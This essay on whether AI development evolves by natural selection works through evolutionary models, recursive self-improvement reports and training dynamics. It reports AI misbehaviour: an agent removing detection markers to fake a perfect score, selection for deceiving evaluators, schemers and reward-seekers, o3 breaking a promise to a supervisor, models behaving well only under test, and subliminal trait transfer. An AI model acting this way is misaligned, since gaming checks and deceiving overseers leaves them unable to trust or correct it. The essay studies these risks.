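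Low heritability reduces the response to selection, as in the earlier model. If copies inherit a tenth of a parent's difference, the gain over 100 generations is about 0.018 instead of 0.18. The problem can be more drastic in Harris's model, where average fitness falls forever if each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is less fit than the last. In the standard biological model, average fitness can't fall without mutation. Harris proves that fitness will converge on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. So selection on self-designing AI could still be effective in the long run with a little faithful copying, even if most successors were radically new.

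The number of generations matters too. If a company replaced its main model every four months, 100 generations would take 33 years, and its methods and aims are very unlikely to stay the same for that long. A passage of text that users copy from one another could go through 100 generations much faster.

Developers also borrow from one another. Suppose each new system takes 80% of its trait from a common pool of methods and data, which has the population's average value, and only 20% from its own predecessor. The offspring of an unusually harmful system are then much closer to average than it was. The transmission term cancels 80% of the selection term, leaving a gain of about 0.0004 a generation. If everything came from the pool, selection would have no lasting effect. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that when AI developers share innovations freely, lines of descent mix and natural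 selection weakens.

This assumes that developers borrow indiscriminately. If they mostly imitate the systems that have spread furthest, those systems have more descendants than a count of their direct successors would show, and the borrowing adds to selection. Measuring this effect requires counting a system as a partial parent of the systems that borrow from it. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where individuals can be parents or offspring to a degree, which at least makes such counting possible.

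### Darwinian spaces

Since so many factors matter, one could ask how Darwinian AI's evolution is instead of whether AI evolves by natural selection. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith compares populations by placing them in a space with several dimensions. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases, able to evolve new and complex adaptations, and others are marginal. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five dimensions, a list Godfrey-Smith himself called incomplete. The table roughly places AI development on each.

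| Dimension | What happens when it is low | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Useful changes disappear faster than they accumulate | Perfect for copied weights, partial for fine-tuned models, unclear for successors trained from scratch |
| Abundance of variation | Selection has little to act on | Low among leading commercial models, higher among modified versions of published ones |
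| Competition over reproduction | One variant's success costs the others little | Fairly high where systems compete for the same users or computers |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning that small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness | Populations get stuck, because no series of small improvements leads to a better design | Uncertain |
| Dependence of success on an individual's own characteristics | Luck or circumstances decide who reproduces | Mixed, because a model also spreads through its maker's money, marketing and existing customers |

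Smoothness probably matters less for AI than for animals. A species usually has to reach a better design through small steps that each work, while an engineer can discard a design and start again. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change through such redesigns, whether people or AI systems do the engineering. They also find it unclear where new variants will come from. In animals, variation comes from DNA copying errors, which occur at most about once per ten billion base pairs in a generation after proofreading and repair. In AI, it might come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers.

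Boudry and Friederich add a dimension that they consider the most important, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process. Designers can direct it by choosing which variants to make and which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second choice has greater consequences. Neither choice is part of Lewontin's three conditions, so a population of AI systems could meet all three and still be far from a paradigm case of Darwinian selection.

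Populations can also move within the space, and Godfrey-Smith calls movement away from the paradigm de-Darwinizing. His main example is cells. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed with one another, but in an animal's body, whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it sits in the line that produces eggs and sperm. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011) discusses this case, and Dennett notes there that cancer cells are an exception, since they compete again. Deployed copies of a commercial model are like ordinary body cells, because they are identical and the company decides how many to run. Systems that copied themselves without supervision, and varied as they did so, would be more like cancer cells.

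O'Connor objects to the scheme because some of these properties may not reduce to one number. She imagines one population whose fitness landscape is moderately smooth everywhere, and another whose landscape is flat in one half and rugged in the other. Both could have the same average smoothness, yet they would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is a way of thinking and that a rough score of high or low may be enough, but O'Connor points out that rough scores don't separate her two populations either. Fidelity is also hard to reduce to one number, because some traits pass on more reliably than others. A fine-tuned model might keep nearly all its parent's vocabulary but lose much of its parent's caution. AI development as a whole therefore has no single position in the space, though a particular trait in a particular population might.

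### The same dispute about culture

Researchers have argued for decades over how much of cultural change selection explains. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped adapt the mathematics of population genetics to culture, described a process they called guided variation. People learn a song, story or technique from others, alter it by trial and error or by reasoning, and then pass on the altered version. If everyone alters it in the same direction, the population soon converges, even though nobody prefers one person's version to another's.

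Boyd and Richerson distinguished guided variation from content bias, in which people compare the existing versions and adopt the one they like best. Content bias changes how common each version is without altering any of them, so it works much like selection. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) explains that content bias depends on how much variation there is, whereas guided variation works without any. Gradient training is like guided variation in this way, since a developer can improve a model that has no rivals.

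Dan Sperber and his colleagues think selection plays a smaller part than the standard models suggest, because people usually reconstruct what they learn. A student who copies notes from the board will correct the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking about it. If people tend to make the same corrections, their versions converge on certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors, even when copying is poor. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) treats selection as the special case of attraction in which a form becomes common mostly by producing more of itself.

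They illustrate this with an invented community that has just borrowed the Latin word "data". Some people say "dar-ta" and others say "day-ta", which fits English better. Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because listeners adjust it to the sounds of English, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" starts out very rare and makes up 86% of uses after 40 steps. A use of "dar-ta" has nine descendants and a use of "day-ta" has 5.1, so the selection term in the Price equation favours "dar-ta" throughout, even though "day-ta" spreads because the transmission term is larger.

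In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five in the previous generation. In the first simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details, which made the songs simpler. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot even more. Songs became simpler in all three, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical, even though selection caused the change in the first, was absent from the second and opposed the change in the third.

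Nettle explains that biologists can usually infer selection from a steady change towards better design, because DNA copying is faithful and mutations aren't biased towards useful changes. The transmission term is then close to zero. The inference fails for culture and AI because we can't assume the same of their transmission terms. If chatbots became steadily more helpful, we couldn't tell from the trend alone whether unhelpful ones had lost their users or training had improved them all.

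Experiments can separate the effects of selection from those of transmission. In a transmission chain, one person hears a story and retells it to the next, who retells it to another, and so on. Each person has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, but the stories still change a great deal. Similar experiments with invented languages have produced regular grammar. Selection can also cause change without biased copying by learners. In another experiment, members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes, and the tunes changed towards features common in human music. Nettle thinks the experiments as a whole suggest a very large role for transmission, which raises doubts about how much selection is needed to explain culture.

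Acerbi and Mesoudi see less of a conflict. They place selection and reconstruction at opposite ends of a continuum. Baby names fall near the selection end because parents mostly choose from existing names, while *Cinderella* falls near the reconstruction end because storytellers rebuild it at each telling. Where a case falls is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on the level of detail at which one examines it. Claidière and colleagues also expect the share of change due to selection to vary by trait. After a 2014 workshop on the subject, Godfrey-Smith wrote in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* that many of the remaining disagreements were empirical.

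Settling them requires knowing who descends from whom, which is often difficult. Two colleagues who exchange drafts of a theory influence each other repeatedly, so neither is the parent. A song may owe something to hundreds of earlier ones. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith on such cases: "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all". A language model trained on much of the internet, including text that other models wrote, could be such a case. Descent is easier to trace among fine-tuned versions of a published model, since each usually has one main parent that a researcher can identify.

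Changes during transmission need not be beneficial, although the term "guided variation" can also suggest that they are. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes guided variation from convergent transformation, in which some alterations are more likely than others, whether or not they improve anything. Training can have both effects. A developer who rewards a model for answers that users approve of may get better answers but also more flattery in every generation, even though nobody aimed for flattery and flattering models left no more copies than the others. This kind of harm would belong entirely to the transmission term and would not be evidence for the transmission-mode argument.

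## How fast training and design work compared with selection

Splitting a change into a selection term and a transmission term doesn't show how quickly each could move a population that starts out badly adapted. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, worked out the speeds of natural selection, of learning that descendants inherit, and of deliberate search among variants. Learning and search are usually much faster than selection, but the comparison assumes that all three push towards the same behaviour.

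### A model of adaptation speed

Each individual in the model chooses action a or b. The environment then takes one of two states, the same for everyone. In the first state, which occurs with probability p, each individual that chose a has m offspring and the rest have none. In the second, only those that chose b have offspring. A lineage's behaviour, f, is the share of its members that choose a.

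If a succeeds 70% of the time, it may seem that the best lineage would always choose a. Such a lineage would grow fastest for a while and then die out the first time b succeeded. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, long-run success depends on the average logarithm of growth:

average log growth = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so the best lineage has 70% of its members choose a and 30% choose b. Any other behaviour costs it, in each generation,

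loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret" and use it to measure how badly adapted a population is. Close to the best behaviour, doubling the distance from it roughly quadruples the loss.

Then p changes permanently. Nearly all of the population still has the old behaviour, but a small share happens to have the new best behaviour already. The old behaviour now incurs a loss Δ, which is also the growth advantage of the better-adapted lineage. Under selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better-adapted lineage displaces the other. In the long run, the population's loss falls at a rate of 2Δ, so each generation multiplies it by e^(−2Δ) on average.

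With inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation, and its descendants start from there. The long-run rate is −2 log(1 − λ). Lo and Zhao compare this learning to training, which moves an AI system towards the behaviour that its objective rewards. Learning of this kind belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

Search raises the rate further. Before learning, the lineage produces n variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, between 0 and ρ. An outside evaluator keeps the variant nearest to the best behaviour. If a variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), search adds 2 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) to the rate, so one variant adds 2 and ten add about 5.9. If a variant can close at most half the gap, search adds no more than about 1.4, however many variants are produced.

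Lo and Zhao's example of large-scale search is the system of roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the agents had produced a proposed solution, which by its account took about 88 hours to reach and another 17 to put into computer-checkable form and verify. An agent would search less if each variant used up some of its resources. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning and λ is 0.1, the number of variants per generation that uses the fewest resources in total is nine when ρ is 1 and three when ρ is 0.2.

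### Selection and learning in numbers

Suppose the best behaviour moves from 0.5 to 0.7. Then Δ is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. If the better-adapted lineage starts at one in a million, it has to grow a millionfold relative to the other before it makes up half the population. That takes log(1,000,000)/Δ, or roughly 168 generations.

Once the better-adapted lineage is common, selection closes about 8% of the population's remaining gap each generation. Learning is therefore faster in the long run if λ exceeds about 0.08. Training that closed half the gap each generation would cut the loss to less than 1% of its initial level in four generations. Selection would take almost 200 generations to do the same if the better-adapted lineage started at one in a million.

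The comparison depends on how far the best behaviour has moved.

| Best behaviour moves from 0.5 to | Δ | Learning is faster in the long run if λ exceeds | Generations for a variant at one in a million to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 | About 2,760 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.08 | About 168 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.31 | About 38 |

The less variants differ in success, the slower selection acts. A trait that gives an AI system only a slight advantage in spreading would need thousands of rounds of copying to go from rare to common, and even weak training against it would act faster.

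The threshold for λ also understates learning's advantage over selection when the better-adapted lineage is rare. With the best behaviour at 0.7 and that lineage at one in a million, learning with λ at 0.02, well below the threshold, would reduce the loss to 1% of its initial level in about 120 generations. Selection would take much longer.

Learning also weakens selection, because the better-adapted lineage loses its advantage as the other one improves. If λ is 0.1, a variant that starts at one in a million will typically stop spreading when it reaches about 1.5 in a million. Even if λ is 0.01, it will typically stop at around 70 in a million. So a population can become well adapted with almost no contribution from the variant that selection favoured.

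Lo and Zhao's own simulations show the same pattern. The simulations moved the best behaviour from 0.4 to 0.6 and started the better-adapted lineage at a frequency of one in 10,000. Reducing the loss to 1% took 145 generations under selection alone, 22 with learning at λ = 0.1, and 6.2 when the lineage also tried one variant per generation. But at λ = 0.01 it took 223 generations, longer than with no learning. Learning that slow still removed most of the rare lineage's advantage before the lineage could spread, and then took a long time to reduce the remaining loss.

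Lo and Zhao chose these values of λ for illustration and did not estimate λ for any AI system. For a trait that developers measure and train against, 0.08 looks easy to reach, since each new version would have to fix only about a twelfth of what was still wrong. For a trait that nobody measures, λ could be zero, which would leave only selection.

Lo and Zhao's model also puts selection and learning on the same timescale, because they equate a generation with one cycle of improving an AI model or agent. At the previous section's pace of one new model every four months, 168 generations would take 56 years. A prompt that users copied from one another once a day would go through 168 generations in less than six months, and the developer of the underlying model might retrain it once or twice in that time. Selection is therefore more likely to matter in populations whose members are copied many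 times between rounds of training.

### When training aims at something else

The calculations so far assume that learning and selection favour the same traits, but with AI they often won't. Training moves a system towards whatever its developers reward, while its spread depends on what users pay for, share or copy, and on how much computing power its owners give it. Training and selection sometimes favour the same trait, as when a developer rewards correct answers and customers want them.

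Lo and Zhao examine the mismatch by giving the evaluator a mistaken target that also guides search and learning. They prove that the lineage approaches the mistaken target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that producing more variants only gets it there sooner. The lineage keeps improving by the evaluator's measure. As an example, they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use.

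Suppose that the behaviour that spreads best is 0.7 but the evaluator rewards 0.6. Training moves the lineage from 0.5 to 0.6 and stops there, reducing its loss from 0.082 to about 0.022. Selection can still bring the whole population to 0.7 through the lineage that already behaves that way. But this lineage now has an advantage of only 0.022 per generation, so it needs about 640 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. A smaller mistake by the evaluator would leave it a smaller advantage, so selection would take longer to correct the mistake. If the evaluator's target were 0.68, the lineage would need nearly 15,000 generations.

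Lo and Zhao treat reproductive success as the true standard and the evaluator as the one in error. For AI it could easily be the other way round. A developer might train a companion chatbot to let users end a conversation, while a version that kept them talking spread better. The mathematics would be the same, but selection's slow correction would now undo the developer's work. (The model has no users in it, so it can't show whether what spreads would harm them. Lo and Zhao address that in a separate model of human and AI populations.)

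Selection eventually outweighs training in this example only because nobody trains the better-spreading lineage, whose behaviour Lo and Zhao hold at 0.7 throughout. If developers trained both lineages towards 0.6, with λ at 0.1, the better-spreading one's share would typically rise only from one in a million to about 2.3 in a million. By then the two would behave almost identically, so selection would barely change their shares further. The model also has no mutation, so selection can't produce the better-spreading behaviour if no individual has it at the start.

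Selection can therefore overturn the effects of training only if some variants spread better than others and escape the training. They have little chance of escaping when a company retrains everything it runs, and more chance among copies that people run or modify outside the developer's control.

Fast training limits what the transmission-mode argument could predict. A change of transmission route changes which level of a behaviour spreads best, and might move it from 0.7 to 0.3, for instance. But if training holds every lineage at 0.6, the systems will stay near 0.6 under either route. The route would still matter indirectly if developers rewarded whatever behaviour spread best, because training would then quickly move systems towards that behaviour.

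### AI systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's learners always move a fraction of the way towards a target, and that fraction is either constant or varies within limits. An AI system that designed its own successor might instead produce something very different from itself, and possibly worse. Harris built a model for that case.

In Harris's model, each program has some probability of producing each possible successor. Harris treats these probabilities as mechanical facts about the program that people can't choose, but people do choose the program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants get. A program's share of the next generation is proportional to the product of its parent's share, its parent's fitness, and the probability that the parent produces it. The model therefore describes breeder selection, in which people decide which AI systems to copy and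 by what criteria.

Lines of descent on Harris's tree of possible programs never return to an earlier program because there are so many possible programs. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs.

In this model, a program with high fitness can still be overtaken by the descendants of a less fit one. Suppose programs A and B start with equal shares, A with a fitness of 3 and B with a fitness of 1. All of A's descendants have a fitness of 1, and all of B's have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is three times as large as B's, but by the third generation B's is larger. Choosing the systems that perform best today can therefore favour a line whose share later shrinks towards zero.

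Harris measures a program's success by its lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. In one example, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness starts at 1 and goes up or down by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A line that goes down at the first step never gets above 1, while one that always goes up approaches 2. Every line that ever takes a step down eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

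However, average fitness doesn't have to rise, and the previous section mentioned the simplest case in which it falls forever. Harris also notes that a worse design could be a necessary step towards a much better one.

Harris considers two conditions that prevent a lasting decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can rise and fall forever. Under the stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking and which the previous section described, every program has at least a probability η of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. These descendants produce only copies of themselves, and if reachable fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit.

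A small example shows why frozen copies have this effect. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 produces frozen copies 1% of the time, and its other successors and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. The frozen copies double relative to the others in each generation and outnumber them after seven more generations. With a fitness of 1.01 instead of 2, they would need about 460 generations. Harris's theorem concerns only the eventual outcome, and as in Lo and Zhao's model, a small advantage could take a very long time to have much effect.

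Locking restores the faithful heredity that redesign removes. Harris proves that frozen copies eventually make up almost the entire population, which means that redesign would almost stop. In present-day development, by contrast, developers keep replacing even their best models. The proof also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new design could be so much fitter that it would far outnumber all earlier frozen copies. A large share of programs could then repeatedly turn out useless while average fitness reached new highs.

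Harris derives the result on deception by dividing fitness into a part due to real capability and a part due to deceiving human evaluators. Harris assumes that the two parts add together, and that a program's skill at one doesn't affect its successors' skill at the other. Total fitness can reach its maximum only when both parts do, so under locking with limited fitness both converge on their highest reachable values. If capability contributes 10 and deception adds 2, an honest line multiplies by 10 in each generation and an equally capable deceptive line by 12. A deceptive line that started as one in a thousand programs would catch up with the honest line in about 38 generations.

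People allocate all the computing power in this model, so human control over copying doesn't prevent selection for deception. But the result depends on deception increasing a system's fitness. If evaluators caught deception often enough, and withdrew computing power when they did, it would reduce fitness and selection would work against it. The automated tests that Harris recommends would remove the reward for deceiving people, but systems could still find ways to score well without doing what the tests were meant to check.

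High fitness across the population wouldn't guarantee safety either. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the good behaviour of almost all the others wouldn't prevent it.

Harris leaves out several features of real development. The programs can't communicate, form coalitions or adjust to how people behave, and they can't merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems. The last omission probably matters most here, because borrowing between developers weakens selection.

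### Who steers development now

Whether Harris's model describes present AI depends partly on how much design work AI systems already do. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, DeepMind counted a code change as fully autonomous if the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and 11.9% met that standard. AI carried out 91.3% of code changes as of September, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures between 80% and 90%.

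The 88% is a loose measure of human control. It includes both changes that an engineer corrected a few times and changes whose core an engineer rewrote, and people may have asked for many of the "autonomous" ones. It also doesn't show who decided what the next model should be like. An engineer could choose the goal of a training run and have AI write all the code, or write code for an idea that an AI system proposed.

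On November 29 DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This description is compatible with people steering 88% of changes, because an assistant can do a lot of work under direction. It is harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant speed-up. The interview is more recent, but a general remark from a lab's chief is weaker evidence than a count of code changes.

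At Anthropic the effect appears to be larger. METR, which assesses AI capabilities and risks, investigated the company with unusual access to internal information. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

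Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automated research must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

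When an AI system designs a successor towards a goal, the change is still guided, meaning aimed at a target, and still belongs in the transmission term. Development therefore doesn't become more Darwinian just because AI systems take over design work from engineers. If AI lets a developer release improved versions twice as often, training closes more of the gap each year, while a rare variant that spreads through users gets no more rounds of copying than before. In that case, faster AI research widens training's lead over selection.

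A mistaken target could also become more dangerous if AI systems both designed and evaluated their successors. Lo and Zhao warn that a self-improving system may carry an evaluator's error from one generation to the next while its measured performance keeps rising. Engineers who direct most changes have regular chances to notice such an error, and they would have fewer if AI systems did this work.

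Selection would gain ground if people also stopped deciding which designs to run and how widely.

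## Whether training is itself a form of selection

Training may itself be a form of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person, another AI model, or a program that runs tests) scores the attempts. A gradient update then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent and other behaviour rarer, much as natural selection does with traits. If training is a strong form of selection, the transmission-mode argument might seem to apply.

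### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists describe competition between variants with the replicator equation. If a variant makes up a share x of the population and has fitness f, then

rate of change of x = x × (f − average f)

In a simple case, reinforcement learning follows the same equation, with reward in place of fitness. Suppose a model has several strategies for a task and uses each with some probability. An update multiplies each probability by e^(ηr), where r is the strategy's reward and η sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For small steps, a strategy's share x changes by about

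η × x × (r − average r)

Suppose a model uses a strategy 10% of the time, and the strategy receives a reward of 1.0 while everything else receives 0.8. With η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of using the strategy by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The model uses the strategy 12% of the time after one update, 45% after ten and 86% after twenty.

Plain gradient updates help rare strategies less than the exponential rule does. If a model keeps an adjustable score for each strategy, training can raise a strategy's score only when the model tries it. With the same rewards and step size, the strategy would take about 57 updates on average to go from 10% to 86%. Starting from 1%, it would take about 270 updates to reach 50%, compared with 23 under the exponential rule. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the model already tends to do, and a strategy it never tries gets no direct reinforcement.

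Researchers have long used replicator equations to analyse reinforcement learning with several agents. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that these analyses often average out the randomness of training, though that randomness can make real runs differ from one another.

### What counts as the population

Earlier, the whole model counted as the individual, so training went into the transmission term of the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, instead treat each prompt-answer pair as an individual. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%, their fitness is 1.2, the fitness of the rest is 0.8, and the selection term is 0.1, as with the helpers and idlers. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model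 wrote it, so the transmission term is zero.

But this result follows from what is counted as an individual, and it would hold for any kind of training. Fine-tuning a model on polite answers written by hand would also change the probabilities of its answers, so it would count as selection too. Because a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, even an answer that no version had ever produced would count as an existing variant whose share grew when training made it more likely. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, separates selection from transmission differently. Its selection term covers changes in how often the model produces variants already within its range, and its transmission term covers shifts into new kinds of sequence.

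It may be more useful to ask where new variants come from. SensorimotorAI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) summarises a talk in which Mani Hamidi groups reinforcement learning with "instructional" processes, in which a signal directs how the learner changes. Under selection, by contrast, variants arise without regard to what will succeed. Reinforcement learning seems to involve some of both. A score doesn't contain a better answer, so the model has to find one by trying, whereas pretraining supplies the correct next token every time. But an update changes weights that many answers share, so the next attempts are already biased towards whatever earned reward.

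The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that strong training pushes a model towards whatever strategies earn reward, whether or not they fit any human-like character. If reinforcement learning instead only chose among the characters that the model can simulate after pretraining, the model's reasoning should stay broadly human-like.

### What spreads during training

Reward can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, varied how often the suggestion was right, and then tested whether wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

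Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended up ignoring them. When the suggestions were right half the time, one of three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two of three did. Following suggestions that are right half the time beats guessing among four options but earns only about half the possible reward. The same model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly when trained without suggestions. So selection sometimes produced a shortcut even though the model could learn a much better strategy, and runs with the same set-up had different results.

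Soubki and colleagues call this kind of spread "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. The comparison is a little loose, because floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame, whereas following a suggestion that was usually right earned reward. Their equation, which they describe as a way to account for changes between versions of a model, doesn't forecast those changes.

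Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework meant to identify the training pressures that make a trait spread, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, meaning training tasks with their own ways of earning reward. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

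Training in varied environments could favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one place. Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 updates. If all of them use one environment, a trick that works only there can get reinforcement from all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can get reinforcement from at most ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still get it from all 1,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

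*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of the same idea, finds that reward-seeking takes over once there are enough environments, even if it starts out very rare. For this to happen, reward-seeking must give better results on average from the start and transfer between environments at least as well as other skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which is probably unrealistic.

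Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply selection to what they call cognitive patterns, computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. If training reward is all that decides this, several quite different motivations can do equally well:

- A reward-seeker pursues reward itself.
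- A schemer wants something else that it can get only if developers deploy it, and so pursues reward as a means.
- A patchwork of narrow drives, each suited to some of the tasks, can add up to the same high-scoring behaviour.

Training on behaviour can't select between motivations that produce the same behaviour during training, though they might lead to very different behaviour after deployment. The developer's intended motivation is at a disadvantage wherever a flawed grader rewards something else more.

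Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to always select the fittest motivation. Pretraining makes some patterns much more likely than others, and many current AI systems probably finish training without learning certain cheats because they never tried them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection could change its motivations.

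The best evidence that reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is

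how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers instead would have a negative gap. Teaching two copies opposite beliefs matters, since a single copy might adopt a style only because the documents mentioned it often.

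Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set authorities other than the grader against each other. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish its task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version.

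To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't undermine the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning needn't produce a reward-seeker.

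### Strategies without hosts

A training run has no close equivalent of a host whose success determines how many copies a symbiont leaves. The competing strategies are all in one set of weights, so a developer who copies the weights copies every strategy, whether it helps or harms users. This resembles strict vertical transmission with the model as host, but it doesn't make the strategies good for users, because how common each strategy becomes depends on the grader.

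Training sometimes involves no users. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, so completing it earns reward in every situation. When users do rate answers, they may reward flattery that doesn't benefit them.

The route also doesn't explain which strategy wins, because all the strategies in a single run have the same route. Changing the grader, however, can reverse the outcome while the route stays the same. If the strategy in the first example scored 0.6 instead of 1.0, it would fall from 10% to about 0.2% after twenty updates.

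Whether a company rejects a whole model can still affect which strategies survive. Mallen and Shlegeris stress that companies test their models before deployment and change the training if they dislike the results. If a strategy earns high reward but gets the model rejected, the strategy is lost too. Suppose a cheating strategy takes over in half of a company's training runs, and the company rejects nine in ten of the cheating models and one in ten of the others. Then only 10% of the models that pass cheat. But if the cheating models behave well whenever they recognise a test, so that the company rejects both kinds equally often, half of the models that pass are cheating models.

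Strains that share a host face the same trade-off between growing fast and keeping the host alive. Strategies in the same model also share a fate, so each benefits, in the evolutionary sense, when the company keeps the model. This is breeder selection, because the company uses its tests to choose which models to keep, and users benefit only as far as those tests reflect what is good for them.

### Traits that pass between models

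Strategies can also spread from one model to another. Text that one model writes may end up on the internet and then in another model's training data. Developers also use distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student can be expected to learn whatever is visible in those outputs, such as a writing style or a way of solving problems.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on traits through outputs that have no visible connection to them. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. When the researchers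 deliberately made teachers harmful, those teachers also passed on some of their harmful behaviour, even after the researchers filtered the data.

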